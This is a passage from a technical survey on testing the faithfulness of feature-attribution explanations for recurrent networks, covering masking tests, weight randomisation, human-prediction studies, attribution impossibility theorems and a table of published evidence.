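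Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune the network once on random masks, without using any explanation. The test then removes no more inputs than the network was trained to handle. Suppose a sepsis record has 525 cells, fine-tuning masks up to 10% of them, and an explanation selects 105. The test would remove about half of those 105 at random. To check their method, they added increasing amounts of noise to an explanation, so they knew the correct ranking of the versions. On images, time series and text, the method recovered this ranking better than earlier tests did. F-Fidelity tests the fine-tuned network, so the hospital should either use that network or check that its predictions match the original's.

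Forecasting results also vary widely between datasets. In *NVExplain* (2026), an explanation passes if masking its top-ranked steps changes the forecast by at least a set amount, and by clearly more than masking random or bottom-ranked steps does.

| Data | Random ranking | Integrated Gradients | TimeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers | 13.9% | 83.8% | 99.1% |
| Exchange rates | 17.3% | 83.8% | 67.6% |
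| Influenza | 17.0% | 76.1% | 44.4% |
| Weather | 7.4% | 48.5% | 64.8% |

TimeSHAP did much better than a random ranking on all four, but its near-perfect result on the first was a poor predictor of its result on the third. The TempShap experiments found that changing the replacement values can reverse the order of two methods, so testers should try at least two kinds of replacement. They should also report yes and no predictions separately. The random comparison should mask runs of hours as long as those the explanation masks, because scattered gaps can disturb a recurrent network more than one continuous gap.

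### Randomising the weights

An explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced a test of this that measures how much attributions change after randomising either a model's weights or its training labels.

For a recurrent network, the weight test could work as follows:

1. Compute explanations for a few hundred records.
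2. Shuffle the entries in the output weights, then in the recurrent weights and finally in the input weights.
3. Recompute the explanations after each stage.
4. Measure how similar the new rankings are to the originals.

If the rankings hardly change, they probably come from the data or the explanation method, not from what the network has learned. Integrated Gradients, for example, multiplies each gradient by the input's distance from its baseline, so an extreme reading can rank highly even in a network with random weights.

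A random LSTM may also show vanishing saliency, with larger gradients at later steps, so its explanations could resemble the trained network's even if the feature rankings within each step were completely different. Comparing rankings within each step avoids this problem.

Passing the test shows only that an explanation depends on the weights. KernelSHAP should pass easily because it uses the network's outputs, even if its baseline is not sensible. A mimic tree can also pass while using a correlated reading in place of the one the network uses. Published results for recurrent networks are hard to find, even though the test needs no labels and little computation.

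### Asking people to predict the output

If an explanation is meant to help people, they should be able to use it to predict what the network will do. The tester shows participants several records with explanations, then gives them new records and asks them to predict the network's answers. A control group sees the same records without explanations. Half of the correct answers should be yes and half no, so that participants can't score well by always giving the same answer.

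If people are right 60% of the time without explanations and 70% with them, the study needs about 360 answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Several answers from one person are not independent, so the number needed is higher.

The house-price study by Plumb and colleagues is the closest of those described so far. It showed that better explanations helped people anticipate the effect of a change, but it did not use sequential data.

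In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series*, Saluja, Malhi and colleagues (2021) evaluated LIME and SHAP explanations of a consultancy's sales forecasts. They report that the explanations greatly helped non-specialists understand the predictions. However, the forecasting model was a support vector regression, so the result may not apply to a network with a hidden state.

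An unfaithful explanation can get a good score. In the invented ventilation example, people who learned the breathing-rate rule would predict the network's answer 96% of the time, even though the network used earlier oxygen readings. The test should include cases where the breathing-rate rule and the network disagree, such as sedated patients. A faithful explanation may also score poorly because it is too complicated to use.

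### What attributions cannot guarantee

Even a correctly calculated attribution may not show a doctor whether a small improvement in blood oxygen would lower the predicted probability of ventilation. Suppose a network uses only blood oxygen and gives a probability of 0.8 at 88% saturation and 0.3 at the baseline of 96%. Efficiency requires oxygen's attribution to equal the difference, 0.5. The attribution is the same whether the probability falls steadily between 88% and 96% or rises until 90% and then falls.

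Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, generalise this example. They consider any attribution method that satisfies efficiency, which they call completeness, and a form of linearity. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both do. A user has to decide which of two descriptions fits the network near a particular input, such as "the output rises" or "the output falls". If the decision uses only the attributions, then

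$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the lowest probability of accepting the first description across all networks that fit it, and sensitivity is the corresponding probability for the second description. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, and by the theorem, no rule based on these attributions can guarantee a better combination.

The theorem applies only when the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest and the class of networks is flexible enough to behave differently inside and outside that neighbourhood. It is a worst-case result, so it does not prove that attributions will mislead for a particular trained GRU. One could reasonably argue that training rarely produces networks like those used in the proof.

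The experiments make this defence less convincing. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They used attributions to decide whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to an input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. The experiments did not include recurrent networks.

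Their alternative is to change the input and rerun the network. Suppose the output can never change by more than the input does, and the user wants to know whether changing one input by up to 0.05 can move the output by at least 0.01. By their formula, five random checks would detect such an effect 92% of the time. Checking ten inputs together takes roughly 20,000 runs to detect an effect more than 90% of the time. A doctor interested in one oxygen reading could therefore get a direct answer with little computation, provided the altered record is medically realistic.

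*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each network, stay the same across equally good networks and rank every pair of inputs. If oxygen at hours 5 and 6 is nearly identical, one training run may rely on hour 5 and another on hour 6. A faithful ranking would then change between runs, so a stable one has to leave the two hours tied. Reporting them as a group would be more honest than ranking one above the other.

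### Training on the score

Training a network to improve an explanation score also risks improving the score more than the explanation. A tree penalty can shorten paths by making the network predict the same answer for everyone, and ViaSHAP's loss can make Shapley values easier to fit by discouraging useful interactions.

The loss in saliency-guided training penalises changes in output when low-gradient inputs are replaced. One of the tests on film reviews measures something very similar, the change in output when only the highest-ranked words remain. With Integrated Gradients, guided training reduced this change from 0.054 to 0.002. Yet on the synthetic time series, the ordinary LSTM's precision stayed below random. The tasks and networks differ, so the time-series result does not prove that the film-review explanations became no more faithful, but a test so close to the training loss is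 poor evidence on its own.

A fair evaluation therefore needs a different kind of test from any used in training or in choosing λ. For example, a network trained for low deviation could be tested on the flag-and-trigger task, and one trained with masking could be tested on human prediction. The networks compared should have similar AUCs, because a less accurate network may be easier to explain only because it has learned less. Since explanations can be made misleading on purpose, someone other than the model's developer should run the final tests.

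The table summarises the published evidence for the main methods. "None known" means that the method has apparently not faced the test on sequences.

| Method | Known rule | Masking | Random weights | Human prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimic trees from penalised GRUs | Partly passed: most runs found a rule close to the true one | None known | None known | Specialists' comments only |
| Automata from state-regularised networks | Passed on five simple grammars, but missed the counting of parentheses | None known | None known | None known |
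| ReMeDe trees | Passed on five memory tasks; the tree is the model | Not needed | Not needed | None known |
| Witnesses and ExpO | None known | None known | None known | ExpO passed, but on house prices |
| Gradients of an ordinary LSTM | Failed | Failed on brain scans | None known | None known |
| Shapley values | Mixed: TempShap found the right times, but DeepSHAP did worse than random on LSTMs | TimeSHAP passed 44–99% of cases | None known | Positive report on sales forecasts |
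| Saliency-guided training | Failed on precision for an ordinary LSTM | Improved on film reviews | None known | None known |
| ViaSHAP | None known | None known | None known | None known |
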